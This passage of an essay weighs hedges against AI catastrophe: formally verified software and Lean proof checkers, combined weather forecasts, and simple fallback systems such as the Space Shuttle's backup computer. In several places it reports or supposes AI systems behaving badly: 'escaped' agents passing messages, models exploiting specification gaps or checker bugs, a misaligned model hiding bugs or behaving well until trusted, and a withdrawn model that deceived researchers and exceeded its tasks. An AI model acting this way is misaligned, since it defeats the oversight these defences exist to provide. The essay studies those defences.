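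HACMS, the American military programme whose software withstood professional attackers, did this for parts of real vehicles. One of its verified components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. A microkernel can keep programs on the same computer apart. If an attacker takes over a helicopter's camera software, for example, a correct microkernel can stop them from reaching the flight controls.

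ARIA hopes to do such work much more cheaply with AI. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He told ARIA that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data over their own wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where more and more people can use AI to attack them.

Suppose the firewall's specification is that it never lets a message through without a valid signature. There are 2^8000 possible messages of 1,000 bytes, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and a clever attacker will look for one they missed. A proof covers every possible message, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker is a person, a language model or the kind of brain-like AI that Byrnes worries about, or how much more intelligent it is than the people who built the firewall.

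One important advantage of verified software over most other hedges is that it doesn't need frontier developers to cooperate. Scientist AI, for example, protects people only if the developers and users of frontier systems install it. A water company can install a verified firewall without asking OpenAI or the Chinese government, and the firewall would help against a model that somebody had stolen or trained in secret. But every power company, hospital and airport has to do the same, and most of them run a lot of old software that nobody has verified.

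### The wrong specification

A proof shows that a program or theorem meets its formal statement, so the statement has to express what people wanted. Buzzard's example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that if n is at least 3, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

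That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure would alert the author. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, and the statement would be trivially true. The kernel would accept a short proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

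Of 290 AI-generated theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard found about 38 (13%) whose code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. The fact that a paper comes with Lean code therefore does not show that Lean has checked its main result.

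Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof, but not always. The company Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem with an extremely long proof, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is less reassuring for a new theorem than for one that mathematicians already believed.

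Software specifications are often worse, because nobody has spent decades working out what they should be. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The company can add that the output must contain the same items as the input, but the program could still take a week to run, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. An AI system rewarded for passing the proof checker has some incentive to find such gaps, as the boat-racing programs did.

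Bugs have also turned up outside what a proof covers. In April 2026, on the forum Hacker News, bumbledraven (2026) shared a programmer's report of two bugs around Lean-verified code, which itself had no known errors. One bug let an attacker make the program unavailable, which nobody had written a specification to prevent. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed to be correct.

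Even if the service that OpenAI's escaped agents used to exchange messages had been perfectly verified, it might still have carried those messages unless someone had thought to prohibit this in the specification.

As proofs get longer and AI writes more of them, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding ways for people to examine these carefully. She also notes that a company relying on someone else's proof needs good reason to think the proof applies to the system the company is using. If a supplier proves one version of a program safe and installs another, the proof is still valid but doesn't show that the installed version is safe.

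### Bugs in the checker

If the kernel has a bug, it may accept an invalid proof. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a single bug that lets someone prove a false statement can let them prove every statement.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid because it exploited an error in how Lean's kernel handled certain complicated definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian), a forum post that quotes Lean's developers, the developers pushed a fix within an hour. The previous week, they had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

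The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people. A second checker is valuable in this arrangement because a false proof has to pass every checker. The checker nanoda did not have the bug that Kumar exploited, but it had a different one, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that Kumar showed how to exploit both bugs at once. Two checkers that rarely make the same mistake protect well against accidents, but an adversary who knows both can look for one proof that exploits a different bug in each.

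*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes several responses from Lean's developers and users. They encouraged people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, and simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Somebody still has to check that proof, but an attacker now has far fewer places to look for a mistake.

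On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof, made with Claude, of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and mathlib used con-leche and other checks to certify that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in mathlib.

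Nobody understands this proof yet, and it may be years before anyone does. People can still rely on the theorem, partly because they compared it with a statement that was already in the library and did not come from the system that wrote the proof. When an AI system might be misaligned, the best way to use a proof checker is probably for people to write the specification themselves, before the AI starts work, and keep it short enough to read.

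Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But the same models that find proofs are now good at finding bugs, and a misaligned one would have a reason to keep a bug secret. The people looking for mistakes in Lean's kernel may have to improve as frontier models do, though the kernel doesn't have to.

### Harms that nobody can specify

Formal proof works less well for physical systems than for programs and theorems, because a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world behind it, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out. For example, a proof that a pipe's pressure stays within its limit may assume that a sensor works. If the sensor freezes, the pipe may burst even though the proof is correct.

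Even so, the gap between finding and checking can help here. The exact path of a ball rolling around in a bowl is hard to predict, but friction keeps reducing the ball's energy, so it eventually comes to rest. Engineers can look for a similar quantity in a power grid, one that always falls until the grid is back in a safe state. Finding it may be very difficult, and Ammann wants to train AI to do it. Checking that it always falls is much easier, and a simple program can do that even if it could never have designed the grid's controller.

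Proof checkers can't rule out many of the harms that worry people most. To prove that an AI assistant never manipulates its users, somebody would need a mathematical definition of manipulation that distinguishes it from good advice, and a model of how people form beliefs. A government that asks an AI system for an economic plan can't prove that the plan will work, because nobody has a reliable model of the economy. A model that gives subtly bad advice in thousands of conversations might never submit anything to a proof checker.

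No one can yet prove that a frontier model itself is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research goals, concludes that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. These methods can help with the code that a model writes and the software that contains the model.

How much verified software reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Suppose the risk is 2%, and a quarter of it comes from attacks on computers that run essential services. If verified software stopped 80% of those attacks, the risk would fall to 1.6%. The real reduction might be smaller, because an AI system that can't break into a power station's computers may try to persuade an employee to let it in.

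## Physics-based weather models beside learned ones

For questions a proof checker can't answer, such as where a hurricane will be on Friday, an operator can combine the answers of two different systems, using the weaker one as a second opinion. Weather agencies do this every day with older physics-based models and newer models that learn from past weather. The learned models are now better on most measures, but the agencies still run both and can soon compare each forecast with the actual weather.

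### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model solves equations for how air moves, heats up and carries moisture. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, and then works roughly as follows:

1. Software combines measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft with a recent forecast to estimate the current state of every box. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis.
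2. A supercomputer uses the equations to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes.
3. It repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches the day in question.

Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so agencies also run the model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 10 of 50 forecasts show a storm making landfall in Florida, the chance of landfall there is around 20%.

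A learned model replaces steps 2 and 3 with a neural network. Developers train it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, usually using data from 1979 onward. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, without being given the equations. A forecast takes only minutes on a single graphics chip, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026).

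### The 2026 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that guide its staff, as its operations chief, Dan Brown, explained in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) equates this improvement to about a decade of progress in meteorology.

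The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, from the start of the season through 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. He also found that it beat official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Meszaros (2026) reported in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

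The results for storm strength were closer. DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecasts, and the most accurate guidance came from HCCA, which combines the best-performing models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. So a combination beat the best learned model on strength but not on paths.

Learned models can also be very good at one task and very bad at a closely related one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physics-based model and a learned one. In 2025 the learned model predicted storm paths about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess based on historical averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut this error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season, but only for the model's single forecast, not its ensemble. An agency that had shut down its other models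 because this one predicted paths so well would have been poorly equipped to warn people about a strengthening storm.

### When a worse forecast still helps

In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2010), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could be more accurate than either. A second forecast can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than the first.

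Suppose forecast A is typically off by a km, forecast B is typically off by a larger distance b, and neither leans in one direction on average. The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If a forecaster gives B a weight of w and A a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

(1 − w)²a² + w²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

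At w = 0 the forecaster uses only A, and the squared error is a². The slope of the formula at that point shows whether a little of B would help:

2a(ρb − a)

The slope is negative, which means that the error falls, only if ρ is less than a/b. So a worse forecast improves the best weighted average only if its error correlation with the better one is below the ratio of the better error to the worse. The best weight for B is then

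w = a(a − ρb) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

If forecast A has an error of 100 km, forecast B has an error of 120 km, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, adding B helps because the correlation is below the ratio of the two errors, 0.83. The best weight for B is about a third, which gives a combined error of about 93 km.

When A is 100 km too far west, B is on average ρb/a times as far off in the same direction, which is 60 km here. The truth is therefore usually on B's side of A, so moving the forecast partway towards B brings it closer. At a correlation of 0.83, B is also 100 km too far west on average, so its forecast doesn't help correct A's.

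The same formula gives the following results for weaker forecasts of different quality, when the better one is typically off by 100 km:

| Typical error of the weaker forecast | Correlation at which it stops helping | Best combined error if the errors are unrelated | Best combined error at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 | 71 km | 87 km |
| 120 km | 0.83 | 77 km | 93 km |
| 200 km | 0.5 | 89 km | 100 km |
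| 1,000 km | 0.1 | 99.5 km | 100 km |

Averaging in a forecast with errors twice as large helps only if the correlation between its errors and the better forecast's is below 0.5. If its errors are ten times as large, it improves the result by only half a kilometre, even when they are completely unrelated to the better forecast's. A system whose output is averaged with a better one's therefore can't trail it very far and still be useful. A proof checker can trail much further, since it is useful even though it could not have found any of the proofs it checks.

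Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) note in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that the best weight on B becomes negative above the critical correlation. In principle, the forecaster could then reduce the error by moving the combined forecast away from B. With errors of 100 km and 120 km and a correlation of 0.9, a weight of about −29% would reduce the error to 99 km. This is rarely worth trying in practice, because the forecaster has to estimate the weight from past errors. That estimate is very unstable when the two forecasts are highly correlated, and a wrong negative weight can easily add more than a kilometre to the error.

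Even positive weights are hard to estimate well. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and reports that a simple average often does better than cleverly chosen weights. In the example of 100 km and 120 km, a simple average gives an error of 95 km, almost as good as the ideal 93. But equal weights suit only forecasts of similar quality. A simple average beats A alone only when B's typical error is less than 1.73 times A's if the errors are unrelated, or less than 1.3 times if their correlation is 0.5.

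This may explain why combinations did well on storm strength in 2026 and less well on paths. If DeepMind's five-day path errors were 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, the ratio of the errors is 0.7, so the official forecasts could still improve a weighted average if the correlation between the two sets of errors was below 0.7. The correlation may well have been higher, because the center's forecasters can see DeepMind's prediction before they issue their own.

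The center's staff also want forecasts to be consistent, which accuracy figures don't measure. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. DeepMind's predicted path for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, had the smallest errors overall but shifted from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought it settled on the correct path sooner. Evacuating an island is expensive, and people may stop listening if the forecast changes every six hours.

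### Combined forecasts in use

In December 2025 NOAA, the US agency that includes the hurricane center, started running a learned ensemble alongside its physics-based one. The learned ensemble contains 31 forecasts and needs only 9% of the computing power that the physics-based one uses, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). In early results, it stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer.

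NOAA also pools the two into a hybrid of 62 forecasts. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the hybrid consistently outperformed both the learned ensemble and the physics-based one in initial testing. So the physics-based forecasts still improved the result, even though they were up to a day behind and made up half of the hybrid. Some of the improvement may come from having twice as many forecasts, but going from 31 to 62 normally makes little difference.

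*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) combined ECMWF's learned ensemble with a detailed physics-based one from the Met Office, the UK's weather service. The combination improved forecasts of temperature and wind at sites across the UK, especially when the two models made different kinds of errors. The study suggests that this improvement may be a reason to keep developing both approaches. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) also found consistent gains from adding ECMWF's learned model to a set of physics-based ones.

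These gains are over a leading model that is only modestly ahead. Its lead is a day in a forecast of a week or two, which is small compared with the several years by which most trailing paradigms would lag frontier AI. The weather results give no evidence that a much worse model would help.

### Record-breaking weather

Many meteorologists expected physics-based models to keep one big advantage in unprecedented weather. Their equations apply to a heatwave hotter than any on record just as they do to an ordinary summer day, whereas a network trained on past weather has no example of such a heatwave in its training data. If learned models fail mainly in unprecedented weather, physics-based models would be a hedge when people most need one.

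Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found strong support for this. For every location on land outside Antarctica, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They found 162,751 heat, 32,991 cold and 53,345 wind values in 2020 that broke those records. One heatwave can produce thousands of these, because each place and time counts separately. They compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast.

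The learned models mostly did better across all of 2020's weather, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went beyond the old record, as if their predictions were capped. These models also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, so a second learned model would have been a poor substitute for HRES. Zhang and colleagues concluded that agencies should continue to fund and run both kinds of model.

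Later work makes the advantage look smaller. One problem is the three learned models' training objective. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has an even chance of being 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 39°C, and will never forecast a record. HRES simulates one possible future, so it will predict either 36°C or 42°C. It will catch the record half the time and raise a false alarm in half of the remaining cases. A test limited to days when a record fell will favour HRES, because it leaves out the false alarms. Zhang and colleagues ran further tests to allow for this problem, and those also favoured HRES.

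Zhang then helped to examine the problem more closely. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Aurora, on the weather of 2022. Their miss and false-alarm rates imply the following results for every 1,000 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
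|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |

HRES caught 263 more records than Aurora but raised 878 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra record. Which model is better depends on the user. A hospital for which missing a deadly heatwave is much worse than a false alarm should prefer HRES, while a power company that spends a lot on every alert might prefer Aurora. Biegert and colleagues also corrected each model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes, and estimated that the forecasts then generally differed little in how much useful information about extremes they contained.

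Someone who mainly fears missing a record can also use both models and prepare whenever either predicts one. If their misses were independent, HRES and Aurora together would miss 34% of heat records (47% × 73%), compared with 47% for HRES alone. The real figure is probably between those two. Using both would also cause more false alarms. Acting whenever either system recommended it added to the risk in the earlier arithmetic about dangerous actions, but here it reduces the main risk because the action is a precaution.

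Ensembles are a fairer test because they forecast a range of possible temperatures instead of only an average. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat records over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. One would expect the opposite if learned models could not forecast weather beyond their training data.

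The physics-based ensemble improved a lot with a simple statistical correction based on its past errors, which brought the share down to between 9% and 16%. The learned ensembles still scored better overall, but much of the older system's weakness was easy to fix. Such improvements are worth checking for before concluding that a trailing paradigm is too far behind.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles, including on weather far beyond the old records. The learned ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold at almost every forecast range. But on wind, one small learned model did worse throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds in the longest forecasts.

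Much of the improvement on heat came from fewer false alarms. In two-day forecasts, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from cases in which no record occurred. On the heat records that did occur, its forecasts were about 3% worse than the physics-based ones by a standard measure. There were only 28 cases of the most extreme heat, and several may belong to the same heatwave, which is too little evidence to be confident about which kind of model would forecast an unprecedented heatwave better.

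Datasets can disagree about whether a record was broken. Wessel and colleagues found about 620,000 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and about 800,000 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only about 320,000 appeared in both. The choice of data also changes some of the rankings. When the team used measurements from 5,778 weather stations instead, the learned ensembles were ahead again, but they missed about half of the records entirely, compared with about 62% for the physics-based ensemble.

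The claim that physics-based models are better at extremes is therefore now too broad. It holds up best for wind, and for users who care much more about missed records than about false alarms. But physics-based models can improve a combined forecast even if they aren't better at extremes, as long as their errors differ enough from those of the learned models.

### Shared data and starting conditions

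Learned weather models depend partly on physics-based ones. They are usually trained on ERA5, which ECMWF produced by combining old measurements with a physics-based model that filled in the weather wherever nobody had measured it. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis produced by a physics-based system. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes NOAA's learned model as an AI-based emulator of the agency's physics-based model.

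Learned models can inherit faults from physics-based ones. Physics-based models have trouble with the calm layer of air that forms near the ground at night. Wessel and colleagues found a weaker version of the same day-and-night pattern of errors in learned models, and suggest it may come from the training data.

A shared starting point also limits what combining forecasts can achieve, because an error in it is a small-scale common-cause failure. Suppose A and B are typically off by 100 km and 120 km, and both errors include the same 60 km because the analysis put the storm in the wrong place. If the rest of their errors are unrelated, the best combination is off by about 87 km. Adding more models that start from the same analysis would reduce the error further, but never below 60 km, whatever weights the forecaster chose.

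This dependence gives agencies a reason to keep running physics-based models even if their forecasts have no value as a second opinion. If agencies switched them off, most learned models would lose their starting conditions, and developers would lose their main source of new training data. This may change, because the first learned models that forecast directly from measurements have appeared.

The weather case shows that a newer system can come to depend on an older one's output. This makes the older system valuable but a worse hedge, because some of its failures will also cause the newer system to fail. The case is not evidence that trailing AI paradigms in general are indispensable, since frontier language models do not start each answer from the output of a world model or a set of hand-written rules.

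### Differences from an AI catastrophe

Weather agencies can measure how correlated two models' errors are because they see the outcome of every forecast within days. With 1,000 separate forecasts, a forecaster who measures a correlation of 0.5 can be fairly sure that the true value is between about 0.45 and 0.55. With ten, it could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the forecaster can't tell whether the second model provides a very useful second opinion or a useless one. This correlation can't be measured for AI catastrophes because there are no past cases and nobody can safely create any.

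Forecasters can also correct their methods after a failure. Many people can die because of a bad hurricane forecast, but the agency survives, studies what went wrong and can change the weights before the next storm. A sufficiently bad AI failure might leave nobody able to make corrections.

The weather also doesn't respond to how people forecast it, but a misaligned AI system might respond to how people check it. It could look for cases that the other models also get wrong, or behave well for years so that people trust it before it fails. Its good record on ordinary tasks would give it a large weight in any combination based on past accuracy, just as DeepMind's model was included in the hurricane center's guidance because of its record. Even without an adversary, a correction learned from past errors can make forecasts worse when conditions change. Kim and colleagues found that some such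 corrections raised the average squared error of published electricity demand forecasts by up to 102%.

Suppose an operator combines two estimates of the chance that an AI agent's next action will cause serious harm. The frontier system estimates 0.1%, and a weaker system of another kind estimates 40%. If the operator gives the frontier system 95% of the weight because of its past accuracy, the combined estimate is about 2%, and the operator may let the action go ahead. The average hides the most useful information, that the two estimates differ by a factor of 400. Brown told the news agency AFP that when individual hurricane models swing wildly, specialists use their experience to decide which ones best capture the storm. An operator worried about catastrophe should go further and hold the action until someone has found out why the estimates differ so much.

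## Fallback systems: the Space Shuttle's backup software and withdrawn AI models

An operator who stops trusting a frontier system may have to take it out of service, and something else must then do at least its essential work. Engineers who build spacecraft, airliners and reactors have relied for decades on backups much less capable than the primary systems.

### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

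Apollo astronauts had a digital computer for navigation and guidance, but they could also use an analogue control system or fire the thrusters directly. The Space Shuttle had no such direct manual control, so its crew depended entirely on software. Four identical computers ran the critical functions, which protected the crew if one broke. But all four ran the same program, so one programming error could disable them together. The original design had no protection against this. According to *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, NASA eventually added a backup because it feared such an error and was concerned about how complicated it was to keep the four computers synchronised.

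Humphrey and Price's *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System* describes three options. NASA could build more redundancy into the main program, but its designers were already doing everything practical. It could pay a separate team to write a second full version, but this would cost too much and duplicate functions that nobody needs in an emergency. The third option, which NASA chose, was to have a separate team write a smaller program with fewer functions.

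IBM wrote the main program, and contractors led by Rockwell wrote the backup, which ran on a fifth computer. The main program used more than 400,000 words of memory and the backup about 100,000. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains that the backup contained only what it needed to safely complete the climb to orbit or the return to Earth, keep control in orbit and manage some onboard systems.

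NASA's first version was even more modest. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the backup for the early landing tests had about 12,000 words and was originally meant to keep the vehicle stable long enough for the crew to bail out.

During a flight the backup followed what the main system was doing so that it could take over at any moment. The commander or pilot switched to it by pressing a button on the control stick, which the astronaut Mullane (2015) heard a colleague call the "I'm dying button". To keep faults from spreading, NASA let no data pass from the backup to the main computers. The backup took only a few essential items from the four main computers, compared their copies and rejected implausible values.

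According to Mullane, nobody pressed the button to engage the backup software in 135 missions. This is weak evidence that the backup would have worked. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites NASA estimates that the risk of a fatal software error during the climb to orbit was 1 in 600 on the first flight and 1 in 4,400 near the end of the programme. At those rates, the expected number of such errors in 135 flights is between 0.03 and 0.23, so the backup would probably have gone unused whether or not it worked.

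Orr, who tested the main software before the first flight, provides better evidence. He lists seven potentially fatal errors that nobody found until after they had been in the software for at least one flight or launch attempt, and assesses whether the backup would have saved the crew from each:

- In three cases it would have. One of these errors appeared in a simulator in September 1981, while a crew was practising an emergency landing in Spain. The main computers froze, and the backup took over successfully after ten seconds.
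- In three cases it might have. For one of these errors, the crew would have had only four seconds to switch. For another, they would have had to notice that something was wrong before the shuttle became impossible to save. For the third, it depended on whether the shuttle was still in a recoverable state.
- In one case it would not have, because the error left the steering thrusters without fuel.

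In the four doubtful or hopeless cases, the main problem was the state of the shuttle by the time the backup took over, so a more capable backup would not have helped much.

The backup was also a lot of trouble. About 20 minutes before the planned first launch on 10 April 1981, technicians found that they could not synchronize it with the main system (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*). The shuttle flew two days later. Chevers writes that the cause was a timing error in the main system, and that the mission could have succeeded anyway.

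The backup's independence was also hard to maintain. To save money, its developers reused test data from the main system. In one test case the two systems' results matched closely but were both wrong. The reused tests mostly began from fairly normal flight conditions, although the crew would switch to the backup only after a massive failure, so the developers had to devise about 100 extra cases with much worse starting conditions, which they combined into 37 test runs.

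NASA had meant to remove the backup after the first few flights, but left it in place because engineers kept changing the main software and hidden errors disappeared only gradually.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a general design for such systems, known as Simplex, in 2001. A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A small piece of decision logic switches to the simple controller if the machine is about to leave the set of states from which that controller can recover. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

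The switch has to happen well before the machine reaches its limits. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo compares this to driving a car towards a wall, where braking at the last moment is too late to prevent a crash.

Suppose a complex controller is driving a vehicle towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can do nothing except brake, which slows the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from a speed v takes v²/10 metres, or 40 metres here. But if the decision logic checks only twice a second, switching at 40 metres is too late, because the complex controller could spend the half-second before the next check accelerating. If it can gain 2 metres per second every second, then by the next check:

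- the vehicle has travelled up to 10.25 metres
- its speed is up to 21 metres per second
- braking from that speed takes 44.1 metres

The logic must therefore switch if the wall is less than about 54 metres away. If it switched only at 30 metres, the vehicle would hit the wall at 10 metres per second.

The simple controller in this example couldn't drive to the shops. The complex one can stay in charge for longer if the simple one has stronger brakes or the switch happens faster. With brakes twice as strong, the complex controller could stay in charge until the wall was 32 metres away. If a person took three seconds to decide, the switch would have to begin about 137 metres from the wall.

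For more complicated machines, engineers identify the recoverable states by finding a quantity that always falls while the simple controller runs the machine. Ammann hopes AI will do this for power grids. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that such a quantity is not easy to find for systems whose controllers learn, which is another reason to keep the backup simple. Where nobody has a precise model of the machine, as in some chemical plants, Foo suggests finding the recoverable states by experiment.

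Simple backups also take little effort to build. In Sha's model, as Foo presents it, the chance that a program works is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent on it, in suitable units. With a complexity of 1 and an effort of 10, a program fails 9.5% of the time. If managers divide the same effort among three equally complex versions and take a majority vote, the system fails 17% of the time, because each version is much less reliable. If they spend nine units on the main program and one on a backup a tenth as complex, both fail together only 1% of the time. This assumes independent failures and a perfect switch to the backup, which is generous, but a backup with a small job clearly needs far less effort than the main system.

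The Boeing 777, for example, has two controllers. According to Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the normal controller is new and sophisticated, while the second uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the older one can handle.

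The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar view of digital systems that protect reactors. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) says a plant must have a diverse backup if a common-cause failure would add significantly to risk and the applicant can't show that other measures deal with it. The applicant must also explain why the same fault is unlikely to disable both systems. The backup may do a different job from the main system, and it may be ordinary equipment if it is reliable enough. It can be automatic or manual, as long as it acts within an acceptable time. Plants also need independent displays and controls in the main control room, unless they can show that another approach is about as safe.

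A fallback has to bring things to a safe state from wherever the main system leaves them, and the switch has to happen while that is still possible. It doesn't have to match the main system's performance. This helps the case for trailing paradigms, because a system several years behind the frontier could meet these requirements, but an old version of the frontier system could meet them too.

### The older model as a substitute

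On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

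Nobody needed a different kind of AI to fill the gap, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier the same month. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released another language model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withdrawing a model that people already relied on would be more disruptive, but the obvious substitute would still be its predecessor. People know how to use it and have had time to discover its faults, and it is usually only months behind.

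A trailing paradigm has to be a better fallback than an older frontier model. By the lag formula, an alternative with 1% of the frontier's effective compute is two to three years behind. An operator willing to accept a system that weak could also go back to a frontier model from two or three years ago. The alternative is therefore the better fallback only if the fault is older than the alternative's lag. If the fault began with a training method that developers adopted a year ago, the operator could use the last model from before the change.

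An older model may be safe enough even if it has the same fault. Suppose all language models tend to pursue goals of their own, but only very capable ones can do much harm that way. A model from 2023 would then be an acceptable fallback despite its misalignment.

| Where the fault lies | Best fallback |
|---|---|
| In one model | The previous model |
| In every model since a change in training | The last model from before the change |
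| In all language models, but dangerous only in very capable ones | An older, weaker language model |
| In all language models, and dangerous even in weak ones | Another kind of AI, ordinary software, people, or stopping |

The last row covers only a few cases. Someone might discover a piece of text that takes control of any language model that reads it. Going back to an older model would then be as useless as the backup on the first Ariane 5 rocket. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount that the rocket's active navigation unit shut down because of a numerical error, and that the backup, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason. Older models might also be unsafe if a misaligned frontier model could recruit them, or if an attacker had planted a hidden weakness in text that every developer used for training.

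In such a case, another kind of AI would still have to do the job. A recurrent language model could probably answer a company's email, but it might follow the same malicious instructions. A world model trained on video can't answer email, though it wouldn't follow those instructions.

The solution may be to give up on a general fallback. The shuttle's backup did a few essential jobs, and most organisations could identify a few of their own. A hospital needs to know which patients are allergic to which drugs, and a power company needs to keep supply and demand in balance. Conventional software already does such work. For most purposes, maintaining that software and keeping staff who can use it is probably a better fallback than a new paradigm, and much cheaper.

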